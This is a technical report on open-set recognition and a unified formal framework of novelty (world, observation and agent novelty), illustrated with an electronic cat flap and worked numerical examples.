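# From Open-Set Recognition to a Unified Formal Theory of Novelty

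## Open-set recognition and its measure of risk

Open-set recognition is classification in which some inputs may belong to classes absent from the training data. An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of categories, such as dogs, frogs and birds, and assigns every picture to one of them. An open-set classifier can also return "unknown", and should do so when the picture shows a raccoon. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of the task. It also introduced open space risk, which measures how much of the feature space that a classifier accepts as known lies far from all its training data.

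Two of the four authors, Walter Scheirer and Terrance Boult, later worked with a larger group on the general theory of novelty that is the subject of this report, published in 2020 and 2021. It concerns what it means for something to be new to an agent, whether the agent sorts pictures or plays a game. The theory keeps the older idea that new means far from experience. The classifier version of that idea is simpler, and its weaknesses explain much of what the general theory adds.

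### Known and unknown classes

A classifier turns each picture into a feature vector, a list of *d* numbers that represents a point in *d*-dimensional space. Training draws boundaries between the points of different classes. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) describes how these boundaries divide the entire space among the known classes in a closed-set classifier. If raccoons are not a known class, a picture of one still falls in a known class's region, so the classifier labels it as something else, such as a dog or a frog.

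The support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier when Scheirer and colleagues wrote, illustrates the problem. It separates two classes with a flat plane, placed so that the gap to the nearest examples on either side is as wide as possible. This rule is sensible for the space between the dogs and the frogs, but the SVM labels everything on the dog side as dog, however far out it lies. Neural networks have the same problem. Their usual last step, softmax, turns class scores into probabilities that must sum to one, so all the probability goes to the known classes even when none of them fits.

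Why not just collect pictures of things that aren't dogs? Scheirer and colleagues answer that nobody can sample the negatives properly, and they borrow a line adapted from Tolstoy: "each negative example is negative in its own way." Some negatives are available, of course. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, sort classes into four kinds, after Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known knowns:

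- Known known classes have labeled training examples.
- Known unknown classes supply labeled negatives, such as background clutter.
- Unknown known classes have no examples, but the designer has a description of them, such as a list of attributes.
- Unknown unknown classes come with no examples and no description.

Open-set recognition is about the unknown unknowns, and "unknown class" means that from here on.

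### Open space risk

The ideal classifier would minimize its expected loss over all possible inputs and labels. That loss can't be computed because the joint distribution of inputs and labels is unknown, so designers usually minimize the empirical risk, which is the error on the training data. Scheirer and colleagues pointed out that the designer also knows where the training data are. Far from all of them, there is no good basis for any label, and the principle of indifference would give all labels equal probability. Since probability can't be spread evenly over infinite space, they used relative volume instead.

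The cleanest definition of open space is the one by Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*:

$$\mathcal{O} = S_o - \bigcup_i B_r(x_i)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the training samples of known classes, $B_r(x_i)$ is a ball of radius $r$ around the sample $x_i$, and $S_o$ is a ball large enough to hold all the samples and the open space around them. Take the large ball, cut out a small ball around each sample, and the remainder is open space. Open space risk is then

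$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 if the classifier recognizes $x$ as the class in question and 0 if it does not. The denominator is the volume of everything inside the large ball that the classifier accepts. The numerator is the part of that volume in open space.

Suppose, for example, that each picture yields a single number, and three training pictures of dogs have the values 3, 4 and 5. With $r = 1$, the small balls are the intervals 2 to 4, 3 to 5 and 4 to 6, which together cover 2 to 6. A classifier that accepts everything from 0 to 8 as dog accepts a length of 8. The intervals 0 to 2 and 6 to 8 are open space, with a total length of 4, so the risk is $4/8 = 1/2$.

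If an SVM-type classifier accepts everything above 0 and the large ball runs from −6 to 14, the accepted length is 14 and the open part is 10, so the risk is 10/14, or 0.71. If the large ball is ten times as wide, the risk rises to 0.96. Scheirer and colleagues show that, in any number of dimensions, the open space risk of a half-space approaches 1 as the large ball grows.

The example also shows how much the risk depends on $r$. With $r = 2$, the space near the data runs from 1 to 7, and the first classifier's risk falls from 0.5 to 0.25 although the classifier is the same. The definition does not specify which radius to use. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledged this sort of looseness and called their ratio only one theoretical possibility among several.

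A low open space risk is no use if the classifier gets the known classes wrong, so the definition of open-set recognition puts two risks together. The task is to find the recognition function that minimizes the open-set risk:

$$\underset{f \in \mathcal{H}}{\arg\min}\ \left\{ R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}\big(f(\hat{V} \cup \hat{K})\big) \right\}$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the family of functions the designer allows. $\hat{V}$ is the set of training examples of the class of interest, and $\hat{K}$ is the set of negative examples from other known classes. $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the empirical risk on both sets, and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets the weight of training errors relative to open-space risk. The formula is attractive because it does not include the unknown classes, and so needs no samples or model of them.

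A classifier can also do well on the formula by accepting too little. One that accepts only 2.9 to 3.1, 3.9 to 4.1 and 4.9 to 5.1 has no open space risk and makes no error on the three training dogs, but it will reject nearly every new dog. Only the choice of $\mathcal{H}$ rules such functions out. Bendale and Boult similarly warn that the methods they study always have a threshold with zero open space risk, but that the classifier may barely generalize at that threshold.

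Scheirer and colleagues' algorithm, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the SVM's plane and accepts only points in the slab between them. They report that the slab's open space risk goes to zero in a large enough ball. That holds if one divides by the volume of the whole ball. Their definition instead divides by the accepted volume, which gives a risk close to 1 in two or more dimensions, because nearly all of an unbounded slab lies far from the data. Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, also object that the risk remains because the slab is unbounded.

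Later methods dealt with this by using scores that fall with distance from the training samples. Bendale and Boult proved that a suitable threshold on a sum of such scores with non-negative weights can bring open space risk below any level the designer chooses. They added that the theorem does not cover every classifier that can reject inputs. Rejecting points close to an SVM's plane does not control open space risk, and neither does thresholding the output of a convolutional network, because those scores need not fall as a point moves away from the data.

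### Openness

Open space risk belongs to a classifier. Scheirer and colleagues wanted a second number for the problem itself, to say how much of what turns up in testing was missing from training. They called it openness:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

The bars denote the number of classes, and the target classes are the ones the system has to identify. With 6 training classes, 6 target classes and 10 test classes, the fraction is 12/16, its square root is about 0.87, and openness is about 0.13. With 30 test classes instead of 10, openness is about 0.42. When all three counts are equal, openness is 0 and the problem is closed. The square root is meant to make openness increase gradually.

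The formula can give a negative openness. For example, if a system trains on 10 classes, has to identify only 3 of them, and is tested on 15, the fraction is 20/18, which is greater than 1. In their survey, Geng, Huang and Chen corrected this by replacing the number of target classes in the denominator with the number of training classes. Openness is then about 0.11 in this case and unchanged in the 6, 6 and 10 example.

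Neither version helps much once a system is in use, because computing openness requires counting the test classes, and nobody knows how many unknown ones there are. Geng and Chen raise this objection to a later open-set SVM whose designers recommend a rejection threshold of half the openness. Experimenters can count the unknown classes only because, as Scheirer and colleagues note, the "unknown" classes in any evaluation are known ones that were kept out of training.

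### From open set to open world

An open-set classifier does not learn from the inputs it rejects, so it will keep rejecting the same raccoon. Bendale and Boult wanted a system that learns from these inputs, and they defined open-world recognition as a tuple $[F, \varphi, \nu, L, I]$.

Let $\mathcal{K}_t$ be the set of labels known at time $t$, with the label 0 reserved for "unknown". The vector $\varphi$ holds one recognition function per known class, each of which must control its open space risk. The novelty detector $\nu$ uses the whole vector of scores to determine whether the input comes from an unknown class. In the simplest case, it compares the highest score with a threshold. The function $F$ returns 0 if the detector classifies the input as novel, and otherwise returns the class with the highest score.

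The other two parts let the system learn new classes. The labeling process $L$ assigns real labels to the inputs that came out as 0. If it finds $m$ new classes, the set of known labels grows by $m$. The incremental learning function $I$ then adds $m$ new recognition functions to $\varphi$ without retraining the whole system. For example, a system that recognizes dogs, frogs and birds returns 0 for several raccoon pictures. Someone labels them, and $I$ adds a fourth function so that the system can recognize raccoons.

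Bendale and Boult write that all the steps should ideally be automatic, but they assume human labelers. Boult's laboratory returned to this reliance on people in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020). The agents in that paper group the rejected inputs into clusters, check the quality of each cluster and only then treat it as a class.

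### Uncertain is not unknown

Classification with a reject option, which predates open-set recognition, withholds a label when the probabilities of the leading classes are close. Geng, Huang and Chen warn against confusing the two, because the reject option still assumes that every input belongs to a known class. The later theory relies on a distinction between unknown and uncertain inputs that Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) drew in *Learning and the Unknown*. A system need not be uncertain about an input that is unknown to it.

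The example of dogs on a line shows why. Suppose the frogs lie below 0 and the classifier's confidence in "dog" is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, a common choice. At $x = 0$, midway between the two classes, confidence is 0.5, though the input may well be an odd-looking dog. At $x = 4$, among the training dogs, it is 0.98. At $x = 40$, far from any input the classifier has received, it is 1 to more than fifteen decimal places. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would therefore reject the odd-looking dog and accept the input at 40.

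Better networks have not solved this problem. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained classifiers on 50 aircraft variants and tested them with 50 others mixed in. Among the unknown aircraft to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9, they measured the share that the system accepted as known. With a plain confidence threshold, this share was 0.484 for an older image encoder, ResNet50, and 0.869 for the much stronger DINOv2. The share of known aircraft that the system both accepted and named correctly also rose, from 0.101 to 0.495. Chen and colleagues' own method, which accepts an input only if there is enough nearby evidence for the proposed class, cuts the share of these unknown aircraft accepted to 0.071, but at that setting it also rejects about 70 percent of the known aircraft.

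Vision-language models trained on internet-scale data also face the open-set problem, because they match a picture against a finite list of text labels. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, found that these models often misclassify objects that are not on the list, and that simply adding more labels made the problem worse. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a multiple-choice test of 27 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash. Even the strongest model chose "none of the above" only about half the time when that was the correct answer. Five human annotators did considerably better at this, although they were no better at recognizing what was in the pictures.

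The aircraft results also pose a problem for open space risk, which counts only what lies far from the known classes, because the troublesome unknowns there lie close to those classes in feature space. Jafarzadeh and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. Many modern networks scale their features to a fixed length, which confines every input to a bounded region and gives almost any algorithm a bounded open space risk. Such a bound guarantees little, since a classifier on the line that accepts everything from −6 to 14 is also bounded, yet has a risk of 0.8. Jafarzadeh and colleagues add that the overlap of known and unknown classes in feature space may be at least as serious a problem as distance. Two animals can differ clearly in the world and still map to the same point in feature space, which is one reason to judge novelty separately in the world, in what an agent observes and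 in what it recognizes, as the 2021 framework does.

Most of the money for that framework came from Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. DARPA (2019) announced it on February 14, 2019. Work began that November, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), and ended in 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) lists three goals: to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterizing novelty, to build AI systems that act effectively in open worlds, and to demonstrate and evaluate those systems in multiple domains. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page specifies a military domain for the third. The agency selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, and it kept the evaluators from sharing the novelties they created with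 the agent designers. In earlier research the same person had often done both jobs, and could hardly avoid preparing the agent for the novelties they had chosen.

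## Three spaces and three kinds of novelty

Evaluators who hide novelties from an agent's designers must still agree with them on what counts as a novelty. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, a paper by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues for the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reports that no such agreement existed. After decades of work and thousands of papers, researchers still used the same words in different ways. If a random sensor error gives the agent a strange input while the world stays the same, the paper counts the observation as novel but not the world.

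Their proposal is a framework rather than a theory. It lists what someone has to specify for a task, and each specification gives a different theory of novelty, so any task has infinitely many theories. Boult and Scheirer's book *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2024) collects chapters that specify these items for six domains, including image classification, handwriting and Monopoly. An earlier preprint with the same main title (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) sets out the same framework as the AAAI paper, with a few important differences.

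### The agent and its world

An electronic cat flap illustrates all the parts. It should unlock for the household's gray cat and stay locked for every other animal.

The world state $w_t$ is a list of $d'$ numbers that fully describes, at time $t$, whatever part of the world the task concerns. For the flap, let it be two numbers, the shoulder height in centimeters of the animal at the door and its coat color on a scale from 0 (gray) to 100 (orange). The world state is (25, 0) when the gray cat is at the door and (60, 10) when the household's dog is. The set of allowed world states, $\mathcal{W}$, can be limited to the region that the agent samples, or even to a finite set of items.

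The agent never has direct access to $w_t$. It receives an observation, $x_t = \mathcal{P}(w_t)$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the perceptual operator and $x_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers, with $d$ no larger than $d'$. The flap's sensor measures only height, so $\mathcal{P}(25, 0) = 25$. The operator also includes any processing of the data before the agent receives them, and Boult and colleagues treat the whole operator as external to the agent.

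The agent has an internal state $s_t$, and a state recognition function updates it:

$$f_t(x_t, s_{t-1}) = (s_t, a_t)$$

The function takes the new observation and the previous state, and returns a new state and an action $a_t$. It has a time index because, according to the preprint, a learning agent may change the function. The flap's states are "cat", "dog" and "unknown", and its actions are unlocking and staying locked. The states that indicate novelty form a set $\mathcal{N}$, which here contains only "unknown". In a closed-set classifier, $\mathcal{N}$ is empty. A classifier's action is the label it reports.

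Actions affect the world through the transition function, $w_{t+1} = T(w_t, a_t)$. If the flap unlocks, the cat comes in and the doorstep is empty. The transition may be partly random. Boult and colleagues concede that in many real problems the world also changes in ways no one's assumptions cover, and then the equation does not hold.

The last part is the experience tensor, $E_t = \{w_1, \dots, w_t\}$, which despite its name is just a list of the world states so far. It lies outside the agent and does not depend on what the agent remembers. Because it records world states rather than observations, the flap's experience tensor includes coat colors that its sensor never measured.

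### Dissimilarity

Since a state is new when it is far from experience, the framework uses two dissimilarity functions to compare a state with the states in the record. The world dissimilarity $D_{w,\mathcal{T}}$ compares two world states directly. The observation dissimilarity $D_{o,\mathcal{T}}$ also takes two world states, but applies the perceptual operator to them before comparing them. The subscript $\mathcal{T}$ is the task, because what counts as a difference depends on what the agent has to do.

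For the flap, the world dissimilarity could be the difference in height plus the difference in color, and the observation dissimilarity could be the difference in height alone. Each function has a novelty threshold, $\delta_w$ or $\delta_o$, beyond which a state counts as novel. In this example, both thresholds are 10. The framework does not specify the functions or thresholds, which depend on the task and the user's requirements. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task, because a novel state can affect the task unpredictably.

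The framework uses the term "dissimilarity" instead of "distance" because it requires only that the measure is never negative, which is the first of the four rules for a distance metric. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues, 2013) lists the other three: the distance is zero if and only if two things are identical, it is the same in both directions, and the distance from $x$ to $z$ is never more than the distance from $x$ to $y$ plus the distance from $y$ to $z$ (the triangle inequality).

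It deliberately drops the second so that two different states can have zero dissimilarity when the difference is irrelevant to the task. For a cat flap, for example, a wet cat and a dry cat have zero dissimilarity.

The classic evidence on the other two rules comes from psychology. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) gave 69 Israeli students pairs of countries and asked which order they preferred when comparing them. Sixty-six preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China, and only three preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

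The effect also appeared in mistakes, so it is not just a matter of phrasing. In another experiment, 32 people saw two block letters flashed one after the other, for about a millisecond each, and had to decide whether the letters were the same. One letter was a standard that the viewer knew beforehand. Viewers wrongly answered "same" 17.1 percent of the time when the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and 12.4 percent of the time when the standard was part of the other letter.

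Tversky was more cautious about the triangle inequality. In his example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He thought such examples cast doubt on the rule but did not refute it. He also wrote that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

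None of this shows that a machine's measure should be non-metric. Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues tried to show that it should, using 20 published results on a face-matching benchmark. Thirteen of the algorithms were not fully metric, including the best, which was 93.3 percent accurate. The best metric algorithm reached 85.65 percent. But the comparison is loose, because the three highest scores came from algorithms that also used outside information, and the metric algorithms were mostly older.

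The framework can do with a weaker claim, that a non-metric measure is sometimes the right one, and there are easy examples. Tversky's own model describes things as sets of features. If $A$ is the set for the new state and $B$ the set for an old one, its measure of how much they differ is

$$\alpha f(A - B) + \beta f(B - A)$$

where $A - B$ contains the features that only the new state has, $B - A$ those that only the old state has, and $f$ measures how much a set of features matters. For a robot vacuum cleaner that has to steer around new objects and has no trouble with missing ones, a designer could set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ and let $f$ count objects. A Christmas tree in the living room then gives a dissimilarity of 1 when it arrives and 0 when it leaves. No symmetric measure can do that.

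The AAAI paper departs further from a metric, which takes only two points as input, by allowing both dissimilarity functions to take the experience tensor as well. The dissimilarity of the same two states can therefore change as the record grows.

### The three definitions

A world state $\check{w}$ is a world novelty for an agent at time $t$ if

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_{w,\mathcal{T}}(w, \check{w}; E_{t-1}) > \delta_w$$

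That is, find the state in the record that is least dissimilar to $\check{w}$, and check whether even that one is beyond the threshold. Observation novelty has the same form, with the other function and the other threshold:

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_{o,\mathcal{T}}(w, \check{w}; E_{t-1}) > \delta_o$$

Suppose the record contains only the gray cat and the dog, and a fox appears with a height of 40 and a color of 80. Its world dissimilarity is 15 + 80 = 95 from the cat and 20 + 70 = 90 from the dog. The smaller, 90, is above 10, so the fox is a world novelty. By height alone it is 15 from the cat and 20 from the dog, so it is also an observation novelty. The neighbors' ginger cat, at (25, 70), is 70 from the gray cat in the world and 0 in the observations, because the sensor does not measure color. It is therefore a world novelty but not an observation novelty.

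An observation $x$ is an agent novelty if the agent cannot map it to any of its internal states, or maps it to one that means "novel". This definition uses no distance or threshold. Boult and colleagues write it as $f_t(x) = \mathcal{N}$, which is shorthand, since $f_t$ returns a state and an action while $\mathcal{N}$ is a set. The condition they give earlier in the paper, $s_t \in \mathcal{N}$, is more exact.

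So agent novelty depends on what the agent does, not on what it should do. If the flap's software labels every animal under 45 centimeters "cat", it will label the fox "cat", and there is no agent novelty. Boult and colleagues state that an input the agent associates with an incorrect state does not count as agent novelty. An agent whose $\mathcal{N}$ is empty may therefore never register a novelty, whatever input it receives.

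In the AAAI paper, only an oracle can test for world novelty, meaning someone with access to both the experience tensor and the world dissimilarity function. In an experiment, the oracle is usually the experimenter. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) applies the framework and uses its dataset labels as the oracle. Once a system is in use, there may be no oracle, so world novelty serves as a standard for scoring agents rather than a detection method.

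In practice, the agent cannot compute observation novelty either, even though it receives the observations. It rarely stores all its inputs, and it has at best an approximation of the true $D_{o,\mathcal{T}}$, which it learned from data or a programmer wrote.

The oracle's verdict depends on $D_{w,\mathcal{T}}$ as well as on the world. If $D_{w,\mathcal{T}}$ ignored color, the same oracle with the same record would have to conclude that the ginger cat is not a world novelty.

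### A repair, and how novelty wears off

In the preprint, the minimum in both definitions runs over the record up to time $t$ instead of $t-1$, which breaks the definitions. When the fox is at the door, $w_t$ is the fox, and $E_t$ already contains $w_t$. The least dissimilar state in the record is then the fox itself, with a dissimilarity of 0, which is not above any threshold. Only states that the agent has not reached could therefore be novel. In the AAAI paper, Boult and colleagues fix this by comparing $\check{w}$ with the record up to the previous step.

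Under the repaired definition, everything is novel at the first step because the record is empty. That hardly matters in practice, since most agents start with training data.

The point at which something stops being novel is more awkward. On the fox's second visit, the record contains the first visit, so the dissimilarity is 0 and the fox is no longer novel. If the software was too slow to react the first time, it can no longer detect the fox as a world novelty. This fits ordinary usage in one way, since the fox is not new on its second visit, but an evaluator may want to show an agent the same new thing fifty times and count how many showings it needs to notice it.

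The AAAI paper hints at how to do this. The preprint describes novelty as dissimilarity between the world and experience, but the AAAI paper specifies experience of some non-novel worlds. An evaluator can therefore freeze the record at the end of training. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues do roughly that in their handwriting experiments, where the baseline agent's history is the training set, with some indirect information from the validation set. A new writer then remains new throughout the test.

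### Eight combinations

Any input can be novel or not in each of the three senses, which makes eight combinations. Boult and colleagues give names to four kinds:

- Unanimous novelty is a world novelty that is also an observation novelty and an agent novelty.
- Imperceptible novelty is a world novelty that is not an observation novelty.
- Faux novelty is an observation novelty or an agent novelty without a world novelty.
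- Ignored novelty is a world novelty or an observation novelty without an agent novelty.

Some inputs get two names, as the flap shows:

| World | Observation | Agent | Name | At the flap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous | A fox comes, the sensor reads 40, and the software returns "unknown". |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | A fox comes, the sensor reads 40, and the software returns "cat". |
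| Yes | No | Yes | Imperceptible | The ginger cat comes, the sensor reads 25, and the software, having lost its data, returns "unknown". |
| Yes | No | No | Imperceptible and ignored | The ginger cat comes, the sensor reads 25, and the software returns "cat". |
| No | Yes | Yes | Faux | The gray cat comes, a fault makes the sensor read 90, and the software returns "unknown". |
| No | Yes | No | Faux and ignored | The gray cat comes, a wet leaf makes the sensor read 37, and the software returns "cat". |
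| No | No | Yes | Faux | The gray cat comes, the sensor reads 25, and the software, having lost its data, returns "unknown". |
| No | No | No | No novelty | The gray cat comes, the sensor reads 25, and the software returns "cat". |

The names help locate a fault. If the flap unlocks for the ginger cat, the household needs a different sensor, such as one that reads microchips. Better software would not help, because the two cats give the same reading on the current sensor. If the flap unlocks for the fox, the fault is in the software, because the fox's reading was different enough.

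The label "ignored" often does not imply a mistake. With the wet leaf on the sensor, "cat" is still the right answer, and software that ignored nothing would lock the cat out. Even a real novelty may be harmless to ignore. If the software takes the fox for the dog, the flap correctly stays locked. To separate harmless cases from harmful ones, the framework needs regret, its measure of the loss from a poor action. Regret is also the basis for two further subtypes, managed and nuisance novelty.

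"Faux novelty" covers two different faults. In one, the sensor produces a strange reading and the software reasonably returns "unknown". In the other, the reading is ordinary and the software raises a false alarm. A count of faux novelties therefore does not show which part of the system to fix.

### A glitch, and a new sensor

Boult and colleagues discuss a transmission glitch that creates errors in a static scene the agent has viewed before. They use it to illustrate that something can be an observation novelty at time $t$ even if it was not one at $t-1$. The table lists such a case as faux novelty, with the gray cat at the door as usual but a reading of 90.

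$D_{o,\mathcal{T}}$ takes two world states, so it cannot distinguish the night of the glitch from an ordinary night if the world state is (25, 0) on both. It would have to return 0 in one case and 65 in the other for the same pair of inputs. The preprint allows the perceptual operator to change with time, but the function still has no input specifying which version of the operator belongs to which state. The AAAI paper handles this more neatly by including the operator's parameters in the world state. The flap's world state then gets a third number, the sensor's error, and the two nights become (25, 0, 0) and (25, 0, 65).

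This fixes the observation side, but the two world states now differ, so the glitch will also count as a world novelty unless $D_{w,\mathcal{T}}$ ignores the third number. Whether a glitch is faux therefore depends on how someone chooses to define that function.

A permanent change of sensor raises the same issue with more serious consequences. Suppose the new sensor reports inches. The gray cat now measures 10, which is 15 below its old reading of 25, so the most familiar animal in the house becomes an observation novelty. The dog measures 24, almost the same as the cat's old reading, so the software returns "cat" and unlocks the flap. If $D_{w,\mathcal{T}}$ does not depend on the sensor, the dog's entry involves no novelty of any kind, even though the flap has let the dog through. If $D_{w,\mathcal{T}}$ accounts for the units, the dog is a world novelty that is both imperceptible and ignored,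 which describes the error much better.

A designer should therefore usually include lasting changes to the sensor in $D_{w,\mathcal{T}}$ and leave out momentary errors. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues come close to this in one of their three tasks, which is to identify the overall appearance of a document. They count a change of sensor as world novelty in that task, but count noise at the moment of acquisition as faux novelty. These classifications are consistent because the task is about appearance and random noise is not part of the page.

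### A change in how often familiar things occur

The gray cat used to come in twice a night, and now it comes in ten times. If the world state is defined as height and color, none of these visits is novel, because each has a dissimilarity of 0 from an earlier visit in the record. Yet the increase may mean the cat is ill, which most owners would want to know.

Boult and colleagues allow for such cases. If the world state includes the distribution of events, such as the probabilities of various items, then a change in that distribution can be a world novelty even though no new object appears. The definition for observations refers to all of the agent's experience, so the dissimilarity function can compare rates or how states follow one another. But the theory doesn't require any of this, so someone has to think of adding "visits per night" to the world state before the cat starts coming in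 ten times.

Even then, whether a change counts as novel depends largely on how fast it happens. If the threshold for visits per night is 3, a jump from 2 to 10 is novel because the difference is 8. But if the number rises from 2 to 10 by one each night, no night is novel, because each differs by only 1 from the night before, which is already in the record. This happens with any slow drift, such as a kitten growing up, because novelty is measured by the minimum difference over a record that keeps growing. Freezing the record at 2 visits a night would make the drift novel once it reached six visits, a difference of 4, but a lasting change of that size would then count as novel every night.

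### A familiar thing that the agent has forgotten

The dog spends a year with relatives, and the software keeps only six months of data. When the dog comes back, the software labels it "unknown". By the original definitions, the dog is an agent novelty but not a world novelty. It is not an observation novelty either, because the experience tensor still contains its earlier visits, so it counts as a faux novelty.

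This seems right. If experience meant memory, an agent could make everything in the world novel by deleting its files, and an evaluator could not count forgetting as an error. The handwriting paper defines an observation novelty slightly differently, as something dissimilar from every past observation in the agent's stored experience. Read literally, this makes the returning dog an observation novelty, because its readings are no longer stored. The novelty is still called "faux" because the world has not changed, but the definition makes the fault seem to lie in the observations when it is really in the memory.

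The opposite case is harder for the original definitions. Suppose the world state covers the whole garden, and a fox has lived under the shed for a year without coming near the door. The experience tensor then contains a year of world states that include the fox. When it finally comes to the door, a function $D_{w,\mathcal{T}}$ that only compares which animals are in the garden will detect nothing new, and the software's correct "unknown" will count as a response to faux novelty, even though the household would consider the fox new. The simplest remedy is to let $\mathcal{W}$ cover only the region that the agent samples, here the doorstep, so that the fox counts as new.

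### Where one space ends and the next begins

Everything so far assumes a clear boundary between the perceptual operator and the agent. At the flap, that boundary is the cable between the sensor and the computer. The boundary is less obvious in a neural network that recognizes pictures. If the network gives a raccoon and a dog the same feature vector, it is unclear whether perception or the agent has failed.

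The framework permits both answers. If feature extraction belongs to the perceptual operator, the two animals produce the same observation and the raccoon is an imperceptible novelty. If it belongs to the agent, the observation is the picture, which clearly shows the difference, and the raccoon is an ignored novelty. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues include feature extraction in the perceptual operator and treat the predicted label as the agent's state, and they conclude that agent novelty and observation novelty are equivalent in their setting. This equivalence results from where they put the boundary between the perceptual operator and the agent. Anyone comparing counts of imperceptible novelties from two laboratories would first have to check that both put the boundary in the same place.

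Later papers changed the agent's side of the framework. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, pointed out that the original had dissimilarity functions for the world and for observations but lacked the agent dissimilarity function that a designer needs to build a detector. They added one, with its own threshold, that can use both the observations and the history of the agent's states. They also explain that a working agent can declare a novelty even when the observation dissimilarity is low, because their agent compares new data with a statistical summary of the past, and an observation can be unusual by that summary even if the full record contains a close match.

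*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) reduces the three spaces to one general unit, a set of possible states with a dissimilarity measure. A designer can use one copy of this unit for each stage of a system and specify how the state of one affects the state of the next. With separate spaces for the cat flap's sensor, cable and software, the designer can classify the glitch as a novelty in the cable but not in the sensor.

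## Open-set recognition as a special case

Boult and colleagues list open-set recognition among the models their framework should unify. They remark that an open-set classifier's action is the class it reports, but they don't otherwise show how open-set recognition follows from the framework. The derivation below is this report's own and uses one choice of the functions and thresholds, which the framework leaves open.

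### The derivation

In the earlier example of dogs on a line, three training pictures have the values 3, 4 and 5, the radius $r$ is 1, and the classifier accepts every value from 0 to 8 as dog. Let the world state be a pair $w = (x, y)$, where $x$ is the value and $y$ is the true class. The perceptual operator drops the class, so $\mathcal{P}(x, y) = x$. The record $E = \{(3, \text{dog}), (4, \text{dog}), (5, \text{dog})\}$ is frozen at the end of training.

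The world dissimilarity depends only on the class:

$$D_{w,\mathcal{T}}\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y = y' \\ 1 & \text{if } y \neq y' \end{cases}$$

With $\delta_w = 1/2$, a state is a world novelty if its class differs from every class in the record, that is, if its class is unknown. Prijatelj and colleagues treat the same idea as the simplest case of novelty, in which a function returns 1 for events in the known set and 0 for all others, which are novel.

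The observation dissimilarity is the distance between features, $|x - x'|$, and its threshold is $\delta_o = r$. An observation is then novel if it is more than $r$ away from every training sample. Such observations lie outside all the small balls, so the region of novel observations is open space. The two definitions also agree at the boundary, because a point at distance $r$ belongs to the ball and does not exceed the threshold. A designer can reproduce the large ball $S_o$ by restricting the allowed world states to those whose features lie inside it.

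The agent has two states, "dog" and "unknown", and its previous state does not affect its answer. Since $\mathcal{N}$ contains only "unknown", agent novelty is the same as rejection.

| Framework | Open-set recognition | On the line |
|---|---|---|
| World novelty | Unknown class | A raccoon |
| Observation novelty | Open space | Below 2 or above 6 |
| Agent novelty | Rejection | Below 0 or above 8 |
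| Ignored observation novelty | Accepted open space | 0 to 2 and 6 to 8 |

We must decide whether to include labeled negatives, such as background clutter, in the record. Geng and colleagues define open space as the space far from all known data, including clutter, while Bendale and Boult exclude only balls around samples of the known classes. If the record includes clutter, a new picture of clutter is not a world novelty, and a classifier that correctly rejects it has responded to a faux novelty. Leaving clutter out of the record is simpler.

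### Open space risk in the new terms

In the framework's terms, open space risk is

$$R_{\mathcal{O}} = \frac{\text{volume that is an observation novelty but not an agent novelty}}{\text{volume that is not an agent novelty}}$$

This is the share of the accepted region that is ignored observation novelty. On the line, the stretches from 0 to 2 and from 6 to 8 have a total length of 4, and the accepted region has length 8, so the risk is 1/2, as before.

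With several known classes, the original formula gives each class its own risk. Agent novelty does not depend on which known class the agent picks, so its closest match is the version in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024), which combines the regions labeled as known classes and computes the fraction of the combined region that is open space.

The formula has no place for the true class. Six test pictures show what that costs:

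| Picture | World | Observation | Agent | Name | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon at 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous | Right |
| Raccoon at 7 | Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | Wrong |
| Raccoon at 4.5 | Yes | No | No | Imperceptible and ignored | Wrong |
| Dog at 9 | No | Yes | Yes | Faux | Wrong |
| Dog at 7 | No | Yes | No | Faux and ignored | Right |
| Dog at 4.5 | No | No | No | No novelty | Right |

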